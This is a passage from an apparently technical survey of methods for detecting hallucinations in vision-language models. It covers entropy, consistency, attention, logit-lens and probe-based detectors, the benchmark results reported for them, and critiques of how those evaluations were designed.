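The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean green, even if they are worded differently, and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings. The method suits short answers best because two long descriptions rarely entail each other in full. Nearly every description would form its own group unless the detector first split it into separate claims.

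### The first systematic comparison

Li and colleagues were the first to compare these families of methods systematically on vision-language models. They tested likelihood and entropy scores, the four consistency checks and a probe trained on hidden states. The descriptions came from MiniGPT-4v and four versions of LLaVA with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

The researchers used yes-or-no questions from POPE and GQA, about 3,000 items from M-HalDetect, and IHAD, their own set of 500 descriptions generated by LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows sentence-level AUPRC using probabilities, samples and hidden states from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

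| Method | M-HalDetect | IHAD |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29.3% | 35.7% |
| Average likelihood score (AvgProb) | 37.2% | 42.4% |
| Maximum likelihood score (MaxProb) | 32.1% | 41.9% |
| Average entropy | 32.2% | 37.2% |
| Maximum entropy | 29.7% | 35.9% |
| BERTScore consistency | 39.1% | 42.4% |
| Question-answering consistency | 40.3% | 54.7% |
| Unigram consistency | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| Entailment consistency | 44.1% | 50.8% |

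On M-HalDetect, the trained probe reached 61.2%, far ahead of every other method. Consistency checks usually did better than likelihood scores, but they required ten extra descriptions per image. The entropy scores were close to chance for this model but better for some others, such as LLaVA-1.6-13B, where average entropy reached 40.1% on M-HalDetect.

InstructBLIP wrote the M-HalDetect descriptions, so LLaVA was scoring another model's text. Only IHAD contains errors made by the model being scored, and only when that model is LLaVA-1.5-7B. Li and colleagues compared each method's gain over guessing on the two datasets, found no consistent pattern, and concluded that the source of the text does not matter much. Their evidence is weak because the datasets also differ in hallucination rate and in how people labelled them.

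The results on yes-or-no questions look much better. On POPE's adversarial version, AvgProb reached 86.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 48.7% for guessing. But Li and colleagues paired every question with both "Yes" and "No" instead of using the model's own answer, so one answer in each pair was wrong. AvgProb gives the higher risk score to the answer with the lower probability under the model. It therefore does well whenever the model favors the right answer, which is different from detecting when the model's own answer is wrong.

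The same design explains why average entropy reached only 50.1% on this test. Entropy depends on the distribution before the answer, not on which answer follows, so both copies of a question should get the same score. The result is weak evidence of how useful entropy would be on a model's own answers.

Likelihood scores can also change for trivial reasons. When Li and colleagues added a full stop after "Yes" and "No", AvgProb for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 86.8% to 58.5% on the adversarial version and from 95.9% to 52.0% on the random version. The full stop carries no information about the object but counts for half of the average.

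In another test, the researchers blurred the images heavily (a blur radius of 10 pixels). AvgProb, entailment consistency and the probe all did significantly worse, which suggests they use at least some information from the image. They are therefore likely to be less reliable on poor photographs.

The probe could not reliably distinguish "There is a red apple and a cute kitten" from the same sentence with "orange" in place of "apple". Li and colleagues found that the swap barely changed the probe's input, which is the hidden state at the end of the sentence. A probe that does well on average may therefore miss an error in a single word.

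### Changing the question and the image

Repeatedly sampling answers to the same question may not produce much variety. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) also changes the input in ways that should not affect the answer. It blurs the image to five slightly different degrees and has a small language model reword the question five times. It pairs the milder blurs with the milder rewordings, collects an answer for each pair, and computes the semantic entropy of the answers. If the entropy is above 1, it flags the vision-language model's original answer as hallucinated.

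The method did better than plain semantic entropy for all ten models on four benchmarks. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open questions about images, detection accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. Blurring alone gave 77.1% and rewording alone gave 74.3%. On MMMU, which has college-level multiple-choice questions, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.7 points.

The gain on MM-Vet probably overstates the benefit. Zhang and colleagues tried different settings on the same questions with the same model, and their final settings scored best. Using a slightly narrower range of blur reduced accuracy from 82.1% to 74.3%, and using a larger language model for rewording reduced it to 73.4%. Accuracy is also a poor measure when the model is usually right, because a detector can score well by flagging almost nothing.

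The fixed threshold of 1 also misses some disagreement between answers. If three of the five answers are "red" and two are "green", the entropy is 0.67 with natural logarithms or 0.97 with base 2, so the detector doesn't flag the answer. It can never flag a plain yes-or-no answer, because five answers in two groups always have an entropy below 1.

Shi, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Inconsistency is Equal*, criticise semantic entropy for a related reason: it depends mostly on the number of groups the answers fall into, not on how much those groups conflict. "Cut apple" and "process fruit" can describe the same action at different levels of detail, while "cut apple" and "wash banana" cannot both be right. In one of their examples, harmless variation produced an entropy of 1.522, while a serious contradiction produced only 0.971. Five answers give these values in base 2 when they split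 2–2–1 and 3–2, respectively.

Their method is for models that users can reach only through an interface that returns text. It collects ten answers to blurred images and reworded questions, and groups them by meaning. For each answer, it then assigns a degree of belief to every group, based on how similar the answer is to the group's members. If an answer is about equally similar to several groups, the method counts most of that belief as ignorance.

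One score, belief divergence, adds up the distances between the groups. The other, belief conflict, is high when different answers firmly support different groups. The final score weights them equally. The following results are averages of the reported AUROCs over all 13 models.

| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | Divergence and conflict |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| MM-Vet v2 | 68.2% | 69.4% |
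| VQA-RAD (medical images) | 64.2% | 65.2% |

The gains are small for a method with several extra steps. On LLaVA-Bench, a simple comparison of the answers' wording averaged 63.8%, slightly better than semantic entropy. The conflict score also relies on similarity between sentence vectors instead of checking directly whether two answers contradict each other. That similarity may be high for "the bicycle is red" and "the bicycle is green".

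### When the model keeps making the same mistake

All these methods can miss an error when the model is confident and gives the same wrong answer every time. Asked how many legs the dog outside the bakery has, a model might answer "four" in all ten samples even though the dog has three. The token probabilities would be high and the semantic entropy would be 0, so these methods would not flag the error.

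Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed semantic entropy to catch claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, treats consistent errors, such as those caused by mistakes in the training data, as a separate problem.

According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of confident errors by text-only models trained to follow instructions persisted across ten samples. Among answers with an average probability of at least 95%, self-consistency had an AUROC of 53.5% for Mistral-7B and 51.6% for Qwen-8B, close to guessing. Entropy at the final layer did better, with 68.6% and 73.2%. Small differences in the remaining probability can therefore carry some information even when the answers never change.

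*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods on two text-only models and found that the methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty. They gave higher scores to responses such as "I don't know" than to confident wrong answers, and they were poor at detecting errors that persisted however the question was reworded.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the weakness with images in *VAUQ*. They used ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with an image that fits common knowledge and others that contradict it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC of entropy fell from 83.2% on the ordinary images to 48.4% on the contradictory ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 68.4% to 44.5%. Chance is 50%, so entropy no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones when the image contradicted common knowledge.

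### Comparing answers with and without the image

Park and colleagues' method tries to fix this by measuring how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty. They call this the image-information score:

image information = entropy without the image − entropy with the image

If the model is just as confident that the dog has four legs when it cannot see the dog, the image has contributed little. The final version of VAUQ removes only the image patches that received the most attention while the model was answering, typically between 20% and 80% of them. The risk score is:

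VAUQ = entropy with the image − α × (entropy without the key patches − entropy with the image)

The weight α controls how much the image information affects the risk score. Suppose the model answers "four legs" with an entropy of 0.20, which rises to 0.25 without the key patches. With α = 0.6, the score is 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.17. Another answer has an entropy of 0.30, which rises to 1.00 without the key patches, so its score is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.70 = −0.12. The second answer was less certain but gets a lower risk score because it depended more on the image.

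The table shows how each part of the score performed on ViLP.

| Score | LLaVA, ordinary images | LLaVA, contradictory images | Qwen, ordinary images | Qwen, contradictory images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 83.2% | 48.4% | 68.4% | 44.5% |
| Image information | 60.9% | 75.2% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| Both combined (VAUQ) | 83.6% | 70.4% | 68.1% | 60.1% |

Image information recovers much of the lost performance on contradictory images, but it is a weak signal on ordinary ones. VAUQ's advantage is therefore smaller on tests with fewer contradictory images. On all of ViLP, its AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 77.0%, compared with 63.7% for semantic entropy and 55.6% for VL-Uncertainty. On MM-Vet, the three methods scored almost the same, at 81.5%, 81.3% and 82.3% respectively.

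VAUQ is also much faster than repeated sampling. On ViLP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, it took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty. But it needs access to the model's probabilities and attention weights, and users must choose α and the share of patches to remove. Park and colleagues chose these values on separate validation data for each model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the chosen α ranged from 0.1 to 2.0. Settings from one dataset can still work on another. On CVBench, a test of visual perception, LLaVA scored 72.3% with settings from MM-Vet and 73.2% with settings chosen for CVBench.

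Medical questions pose a particular difficulty for methods that alter the image, because strong changes can destroy the signs of disease. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, combine mild and strong changes. Their method, VASE, collects ten answers to slightly cropped, rotated or brightened versions of a scan and ten more to a noisy copy. It groups all the answers by meaning and computes:

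contrasted distribution = softmax(2 × P(clear) − P(noisy))

P(clear) and P(noisy) are the group probabilities for the two sets of answers, and VASE is the entropy of the distribution that results from combining them. Suppose 60% of the answers to the clear scan name the right lung and 40% the left. If noise leaves this split unchanged, VASE is 0.69. If only 20% of the answers to the noisy scan name the right lung, VASE falls to 0.58, because the clear scan evidently supported the right-lung answer.

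On open questions about chest X-rays, VASE raised AUROC from 86.5% to 87.8% for CheXagent, a medical model, and from 74.8% to 75.9% for LLaVA-Med. On the open questions in VQA-RAD, a set of radiology images, AUROC rose from 73.0% to 76.5% for CheXagent and from 63.6% to 66.7% for LLaVA-Med. Average token probability did worse than guessing for CheXagent on the X-ray questions, with an AUROC of 36.2%, so CheXagent tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

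VASE does not solve the problem of repeated errors. If all 20 answers have the same meaning, there is only one group and the entropy is 0. A model that always outputs "right lung", no matter how noisy the scan is, would therefore get the lowest possible risk score.

Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, retested these methods with four medical models. Across 16 combinations of models and test sets, the average AUROC was 51.3% for token probability, 57.4% for semantic entropy and 59.6% for VASE. Their own method, CEBaG, reached 67.9%. It runs the finished answer through the model once with the image and once without, and computes:

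CEBaG = σ × (1 + |G| ÷ L)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities, G is the change in the answer's log-probability when the image is present, and L is the number of tokens. Most of the performance comes from σ, which reached 67.0% alone. G added only 0.9 points on average.

A large effect of the image on the model's output raises the risk score in CEBaG but lowers it in VAUQ. The two methods measure this effect differently, CEBaG by the size of the change in probability and VAUQ by the drop in entropy. Still, the contrast suggests that a strong response to the image is not a reliable sign of a correct answer.

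Asadi and colleagues argue that VASE gains little because altering the image barely changes the model's probabilities. In three of the four models, the log-probabilities for real and altered images had a correlation above 0.99. But Asadi and colleagues describe the alterations as rotation, cropping and blur, while Liao and colleagues distorted the image by adding noise, so the result may not apply to the contrast that VASE uses. When the image was removed, the correlations in the same three models were still 0.96 to 0.98, so most of the variation in probability did not depend on the image.

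Comparing answers with and without the image can reveal when a model is guessing from its language prior, but it cannot show that the model read the image correctly. If shade makes the red bicycle look green, hiding the bicycle will increase the model's uncertainty, and VAUQ will count this in favour of the wrong answer. Park and colleagues show an example where the model attended to the right part of the image and still answered incorrectly. Such errors may be common. In a manual review of 1,000 samples, *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that most high-confidence wrong answers came from seeing things that were not in the image or misperceiving its contents.

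## Do attention and internal representations show whether an object was seen?

If a model has recognised the red bicycle outside the bakery, the vectors for the patches that show it should contain some trace of a bicycle, but there should be little trace of the woman by the door if the model invented her. Several detectors check hidden states or attention weights for this difference. Most of them don't require repeated answers or a second model.

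Most of these detectors score one object word at a time, and their tests mostly use COCO photographs with labels from CHAIR's word matching. They all rely on the assumption that strong internal support for a word means the object is visible.

### Reading words off image patches

A model normally turns only its final hidden states into words, by multiplying them by an output matrix W and applying softmax. The logit lens, which a 2020 blog post introduced, applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. The result shows which words the model would predict if its processing stopped there. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied the logit lens to image tokens:

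p(word, patch, layer) = the word's entry in softmax(W × hidden state of the patch at that layer)

Patches that cover an object often give its name a high probability, even though training does not require the model to name what a patch shows. Jiang and colleagues used these probabilities to separate the pictured object from the background in a set of ImageNet photographs. They classified 76.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.3% with LLaVA's attention weights.

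Their detection score, Internal Confidence, is the highest probability that a word reaches anywhere:

Internal Confidence = maximum of p(word, patch, layer) over all patches and layers

The table gives invented numbers for three patches of the bakery photograph at one layer. Similarity is the cosine between the hidden state of the patch and the hidden state of the word in the description.

| Patch shows | Probability of "bicycle" | Similarity to "bicycle" | Probability of "woman" | Similarity to "woman" |
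|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Bicycle | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Doorway | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Internal Confidence is 0.70 for "bicycle" and 0.15 for "woman", so any threshold between these values flags only the woman.

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on captions for 5,000 COCO photographs. Its AUROC was 83% for InstructBLIP and 68% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 55% and 47% for the output probability of the object word. Because the score is a maximum over all image tokens and layers, a single stray value can make an absent object look real, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has more than 18,000 values (576 image tokens in each of 32 layers).

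The score can also be too low for a visible object. When Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to classify patches, accuracy varied widely between categories. They suspect that patches showing people assign more probability to specific words such as "skier" or "girl", leaving less for "person".

### Comparing a word with the patches

Contextual Lens, a method from 2025, uses similarity between hidden states instead of probabilities. The original version averages the hidden states of all the words in a description and finds the most similar image patch. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, adapted it to single objects:

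Contextual Lens = maximum of cos(word, patch) over all patches

In the bakery example, this gives 0.50 for "bicycle" and 0.24 for "woman". The hidden state of a word reflects its context, so the comparison can account for how the description uses the word, whereas Internal Confidence looks up the same vocabulary entry whatever the surrounding text.

Park and Li's own method, GLSim, combines two similarities:

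local score = average of cos(word, patch) over the K patches where the logit lens gives the word the highest probability

global score = cos(word, last token of the prompt)

GLSim = w × global score + (1 − w) × local score

The last token of the prompt comes after the image, so its hidden state can contain a summary of the scene. Suppose its similarity is 0.40 to "bicycle" and 0.45 to "woman", because a person would fit the scene outside a bakery. With K = 2, the local score for "bicycle" uses the bicycle and doorway patches and equals 0.35. For "woman" it uses the same two patches and equals 0.16. With w = 0.6, the final scores are:

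bicycle: 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38

woman: 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.33

The global score alone would rank the absent woman above the bicycle, but the local score reverses the order. Park and Li give a real example in which a model mentioned a dining table at a birthday party. The global score was high because the table suited the scene, but the local score was low. In another photograph, a motorcycle's leather seat gave a hallucinated handbag a high local score, but the global score was correctly low because a handbag did not fit the scene.

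On 5,000 COCO photographs, GLSim reached an AUROC of 83.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 79.3% for the global score alone and 78.8% for the local score alone. The local score's AUROC fell to 76.2% when Park and Li instead picked the patches by cosine similarity, and to 66.3% when they picked them by attention, which often went to irrelevant parts of the image.

An AUROC of 83.7% still allows many errors. Park and Li also compared GLSim with asking LLaVA a yes-or-no question about each object in its caption. GLSim was right 81.8% of the time, and LLaVA's answers were right 79.5% of the time. Accepting every object would have been right about 78% of the time, because that share of the objects was real. The reported precision and recall imply that GLSim detected about 29% of the hallucinated objects at the chosen threshold. Its clearer advantage was speed, as it took 1.6 seconds per image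 while questioning LLaVA took 8.1.

Park and Li also tested whether GLSim can detect wrong attributes and relations by averaging its scores over phrases such as "a red car". On captions for 500 photographs, with labels from GPT-4o, it reached an AUROC of 77.2% for attributes and 70.0% for relations with LLaVA-1.5-7B. These results are promising, but GPT-4o can make mistakes in its labels.

### Adding up attention

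Every layer of the model has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. SVAR, short for Summed Visual Attention Ratio, adds up a word's attention to the image in the middle layers:

SVAR = Σ over layers 5 to 18 of the total attention to image tokens, averaged over heads

A low sum suggests a hallucination, but the sum doesn't show which part of the image received the attention. A word may therefore have a high sum because of attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

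Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, instead measure attention to the text the model has already written. They call this text the "prelim". A high value of their Prelim Attention Score suggests a hallucination:

PAS = total attention to the text already written, averaged over heads in the first layer

They reason that the image should strongly affect the prediction of a visible object. They measure this effect as a difference in entropy, much as the image-information score in VAUQ does. To estimate the prediction without the image, they average the model's predictions over other photographs, one for each object category, which takes 80 extra runs of the model on COCO.

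The entropy difference had an average AUROC of 74.5% across three 7-billion-parameter models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra) and two datasets (COCO and Pascal VOC). A version that compared the word's logits reached 82.2%. PAS reached 85.0% without any extra runs, compared with 80.3% for SVAR. However, SVAR did better than PAS for MiniGPT-4 on COCO, with 88.0% against 85.6%.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues interpret high attention to earlier text as a sign that the model is ignoring the image. Their own comparison of token types makes this interpretation doubtful. These are the first-layer results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO:

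| Attention from the object word to | Sign of hallucination | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text already written | High attention | 84.2% |
| Image tokens | Low attention | 84.1% |
| The user's instruction | Low attention | 83.9% |
| The marker that starts every input | Low attention | 83.1% |

The starting marker contains nothing about the photograph, yet attention to it was almost as useful for detecting hallucinations as attention to the image. A word's attention weights add up to one, so when a longer text takes a larger share, less is left for everything else. In the first layer, the word's vector also hasn't received any information from the image. PAS can therefore separate real from hallucinated words in these captions without showing whether the model recognised the object.

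### Separating support from the image and from the text

A word can get internal support because it suits the scene or follows naturally from earlier words. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, try to separate these causes with two scores. Visual evidence adjusts the similarity between the word and the prompt according to how much the patches support that specific word:

visual evidence = cos(word, last token of the prompt) × gate

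gate = sigmoid(M ÷ τ)

Here M is the sum of the word's logit-lens probabilities over all patches, and τ is the average of M on 100 unlabelled images. The sigmoid of M ÷ τ is between 0.5 and 1 because M is never negative.

In the bakery example, M is 0.75 for "bicycle" and 0.20 for "woman". If τ is 0.5, the gates are 0.82 and 0.60. Multiplying them by the similarities of 0.40 and 0.45 gives visual evidence of 0.33 for "bicycle" and 0.27 for "woman", so "bicycle" correctly ranks higher. However, the gate can reduce a similarity by at most half, so an absent object that suits the scene well may still score highly.

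Visual reliance compares support from the image with support from the text:

visual reliance = image support ÷ (image support + text support)

Image support is the average similarity between the word and the patches, with more weight on patches where the logit lens favours the word. Text support is the average similarity between the word and the ten most similar tokens earlier in the description. It uses the vectors that enter the first layer, before any attention. The final score is:

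VisER = α × visual evidence + (1 − α) × visual reliance

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues give two examples of why both visual reliance and visual evidence can help. In one, a model described toothbrushes in a bathroom that had none. The word was compatible with the scene but had low visual reliance. In the other, a model hallucinated the word "ski" when describing a skateboarding photograph. The word had high visual reliance because of the poles and the person's movement, but its visual evidence was low.

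VisER was tested on 500 photographs each from COCO and Pascal VOC. Across four models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, it averaged 84.9% on COCO and 83.9% on VOC, compared with 81.3% and 80.8% for GLSim. Across four further models on COCO, VisER averaged 81.7% and the next-best method, PAS, averaged 77.4%. The samples are fairly small, with 416 hallucinated objects in the test for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 157 in the COCO test for LLaVA-NeXT.

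VisER also did better than asking the model a yes-or-no question about each object. On a COCO set with equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects, VisER was right 78.7% of the time for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 67.8% for the questions. Guessing would score 50% on this set, so the comparison is a better test of hallucination detection than Park and Li's, which used mostly real objects.

### Looking at the pattern of attention

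Attention to the image may be more informative if it concentrates on one object. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, measure this at every layer. They average the attention map over the heads and keep the 10% of patches with the most attention. Patches that touch, including at the corners, form groups, and the method discards very small groups because they may be attention sinks. It then computes:

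attention dispersion = (1 − m) × H

Here m is the share of attention inside the remaining groups, and H is the entropy of the attention over the other 90% of patches, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the word "bicycle" has 0.6 of its attention on a group of patches covering the bicycle and H is 0.7, its dispersion is (1 − 0.6) × 0.7 = 0.28. If "woman" has only 0.1 of its attention in such a group and H is 0.9, its dispersion is (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81.

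Their other measure, cross-modal grounding consistency, is the average cosine similarity between a word and the patches most similar to it, by default the top 5%. It resembles Contextual Lens but averages over several patches. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two measures because a word's attention can be focused on a patch that does not match the word's meaning.

The final detector is a classifier trained on both measures from all layers, so it needs labelled examples. Nguyen and colleagues used 4,000 COCO photographs, 90% for training and 10% for testing, and had GPT-4o label the objects. A classifier built from decision trees reached an AUROC of 88% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 94% for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. ProjectAway, a baseline named after Jiang and colleagues' editing method, reached 85% for LLaVA and 89% for the other two models.

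No single range of layers worked as well as all of them combined. For LLaVA, attention dispersion reached 65% to 72% within any one range and 86% with all layers. Much of the performance therefore seems to come from the classifier learning how to combine layers.

The detector did less well on POPE, with an AUROC of 75% and an F1 of 41% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only 217 of the 3,556 answers were wrong. The attention measure used the answer "yes", while the similarity measure used the object word in the question. A short answer may give the method less information than a mention in a caption.

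Nguyen and colleagues' results also vary within the paper. SVAR scores 75% for LLaVA in the main comparison and 85% in a later test, and their combination is reported at both 88% and 92%. A lead of a few points over another method is therefore weak evidence that theirs is better.

### Training the model to output a truth score

Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TruthLens*, add a truthfulness score to the model's normal output. They choose a special token that the model almost never writes, such as the marker for an unknown word. When the model is about to write an object word, the detector reads the probability of this special token:

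truthfulness = log p(special token | image, prompt, earlier tokens) + 28

Training multiplies the score by 0.1 and pushes the result towards 1 for real objects and 0 for hallucinated ones. The target log-probability is therefore −18 for a real object and −28 for a hallucinated one. Both probabilities are so small (about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 1.4 trillion) that the model still almost never writes the special token. Another term in the training objective keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's.

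This method requires training. Without it, the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 34.8%, worse than guessing. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on eight captions for each of 4,000 COCO photographs, using labels from object annotations. The table compares the results with those of GLSim.

| Model | TruthLens, COCO | GLSim, COCO | TruthLens, Objects365 | GLSim, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.6% | 83.7% | 77.9% | 72.6% |
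| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.5% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 93.0% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 65.3% |

Wu and colleagues did not train TruthLens on Objects365, which has 365 categories. It still did better than GLSim there, so what it learned is not limited to the 80 COCO categories. But its AUROC fell by 11 to 20 points, and its advantage over GLSim on COCO comes partly from training on labelled data from the same collection.

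Fine-tuning had little effect on the model's other abilities. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE accuracy fell from 85.8% to 85.7%, and its captions mentioned a slightly larger share of objects.

Wu and colleagues designed TruthLens after finding that a linear method could separate real from hallucinated objects in the final hidden states, but the words' output probabilities could not. They argue that the output matrix barely responds to the direction that separates the two groups. Their evidence is a ratio that ranges from 0.015 to 0.024, where the maximum is 1. However, a random direction would give about 1/√d on average, where d is the length of the hidden state. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, d is 4,096, which gives 0.016. This is below the reported 0.024, so the ratio does not support their explanation. The training results do show that the hidden states contain a usable signal.

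The truthfulness score also depends only on what comes before the object word, so replacing "dog" with "cat" in a finished description would not change the score at that position. TruthLens therefore suits words the model has just chosen itself and cannot check substituted ones.

### How much the results depend on the setup

Several papers tested the same training-free scores on COCO but used different samples and implementations. The table shows the scores' AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL. A dash means the paper did not report that combination.

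| Score | LLaVA: Park and Li | LLaVA: Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | LLaVA: Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Qwen: Park and Li | Qwen: Hasanebrahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 72.9% | 75.1% | 73.9% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| Contextual Lens | 75.4% | – | 70.9% | 65.1% | 71.3% |
| SVAR | 74.7% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 70.8% | 73.8% |
| GLSim | 83.7% | 64.1% | 84.1% | 76.1% | 69.7% |
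| PAS | – | 84.2% | 82.5% | – | 74.0% |
| VisER | – | – | 86.2% | – | 80.1% |

The results differ most for GLSim. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues measured 64.1% for LLaVA, about 20 points below the other two results. They used the same model and dataset, and the original settings where these existed, so a difference in implementation seems a more likely explanation for the gap than chance. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence that PAS is much better than GLSim.

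Where the table gives a score's results on both models from the same paper, the score did worse on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA. The only exception is Contextual Lens in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' tests, where it did better on Qwen2.5-VL by less than a point. Good results on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, may not carry over to newer models.

The methods also use different layers. PAS uses the first, SVAR uses layers 5 to 18, and Internal Confidence searches all of them. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, GLSim takes the patches from layer 32 and the word from layer 31. Park and Li chose the layers, the number of patches and the weight w on separate validation data for each model. GLSim needs no training, but applying it to a new model would probably still require some labelled examples to choose these settings.

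Scoring too few patches may miss part of the object, while scoring too many includes background. GLSim worked best with 32 patches for LLaVA, about 6% of its image tokens, and 16 for Shikra. VisER avoids this choice by weighting all the patches, but its users still have to choose how many earlier words to compare.

Most methods score only the first token of an object's name. If a model splits "handbag" into "hand" and "bag", the first token may match a patch that shows a hand. Using the last token instead made little difference to GLSim, which scored 83.3% rather than 83.7%, but VisER fell from 86.2% to 79.6%. TruthLens changed by less than half a point on Qwen2.5-VL, though Wu and colleagues had trained it separately for each token choice.

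The method used to choose the model's words can also affect detection. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' tests, switching from always choosing the most probable next word to beam search, which compares several possible continuations, lowered GLSim's AUROC from 84.1% to 76.5%. VisER's AUROC fell to 82.6%, while PAS's barely changed.

### Does internal support mean the object is visible?

Image tokens can contain traces of objects that are not in the image. Jiang and colleagues tested this by editing LLaVA's image tokens to remove the direction associated with an object's name, then asking for a new caption. Hallucinated objects disappeared from the caption in 86% of cases, but real ones in only 7%. This suggests that many hallucinated objects have some support in the image tokens and do not come from the text alone, and it fits the idea that their support is weaker than that of real objects.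 But the edit can also change the rest of the caption, so some hallucinated objects may have disappeared only because the model wrote something different.

Internal support reflects the model's representation of the image, which can be wrong. Suppose an apron hanging in the bakery doorway looks like a person. The logit lens might then give "woman" a probability of 0.75 at that patch, above the 0.70 for the real bicycle. Attention could also cluster tightly on the apron. Internal Confidence would rank the woman as more likely to be real than the bicycle, and a measure of focused attention would not reveal the mistake.

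Support can also come from the text. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues replaced the photographs with blank images and recomputed VisER's scores. AUROC fell from 86.2% to 71.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 83.8% to 61.9% for the 13B version. The photograph matters, but VisER could still partly separate real from hallucinated objects without it. One likely reason is that objects mentioned late in a description have more earlier words to match, which raises their text support. Chen and colleagues found that Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all closely track how late a word appears.

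## What does training a classifier on internal states add?

GLSim, SVAR and PAS combine a model's internal values using hand-written formulas. A probe learns how to combine them from labelled examples. In Li and colleagues' 2024 comparison, a probe did far better on annotated descriptions than methods based on token probabilities or repeated answers, although it could miss a swap of a single word. Newer probes use more of the model's internal values, and many score individual words. Their accuracy depends heavily on how closely new text resembles the training data.

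### Training a probe

Shi and colleagues trained probes for the six models in HalluWord, following steps that most probe studies share:

1. Collect responses from the describing model and label each word as hallucinated or correct.
2. Run the finished responses through the model again, together with the image and question, and save each token's hidden state at one layer. Shi and colleagues use the layer halfway through the language model.
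3. Train a classifier that turns each hidden state into a probability of hallucination.
4. Average the token probabilities within each word.
5. Choose a threshold on separate validation data. Shi and colleagues tried 19 values between 0.05 and 0.95 and kept the one with the highest F1.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average cross-entropy loss:

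loss = −[c × y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a hallucinated token and 0 for a correct one. The weight c is the number of correct tokens divided by the number of hallucinated ones. Without this weight, a probe could reach a low loss by giving almost every token a low probability of being hallucinated.

If 10% of tokens are hallucinated, c is 9. When the probe gives the wrong word "green" a 0.2 probability of being hallucinated, the loss for that token is 9 × 1.61 = 14.5. A correct token with the same probability adds only 0.22. The weighting also pushes the probe's outputs above the true probabilities, which is one reason to tune the threshold afterwards.

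More elaborate classifiers don't necessarily do much better. Averaged over five models in HalluWord, F1 was 56.0% for the linear probe, 57.8% for a recurrent network that reads the whole response in both directions, and 53.3% for HalLocalizer, which trains an additional image network. However, *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports a large improvement from letting its probe also attend to the hidden states of the image tokens. Those states come from the language model itself, which may be why they helped more than a separate image network.

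*Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a probe that joins the hidden states of the current and previous tokens. Adding the previous token consistently helped, but the choice of layer mattered more, and the best layer was again halfway through the model.

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, trained a probe without human labels. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 images, extracted the objects with a language model, and used three object detectors to decide which ones were present. They then ran each caption through LLaVA with and without the image and compared three inputs for the probe:

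| Input | F1 on hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|
| Hidden state without the image | 63.8% |
| Hidden state with the image | 66.1% |
| Difference between the two | 71.7% |

Flagging every token would give an F1 of about 42%. The probe did much better than this even when LLaVA had not received the image, so it must have learned patterns in the text. Sun and colleagues suspect that it learned where in a caption hallucinations tend to occur.

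### Predicting errors before the model answers

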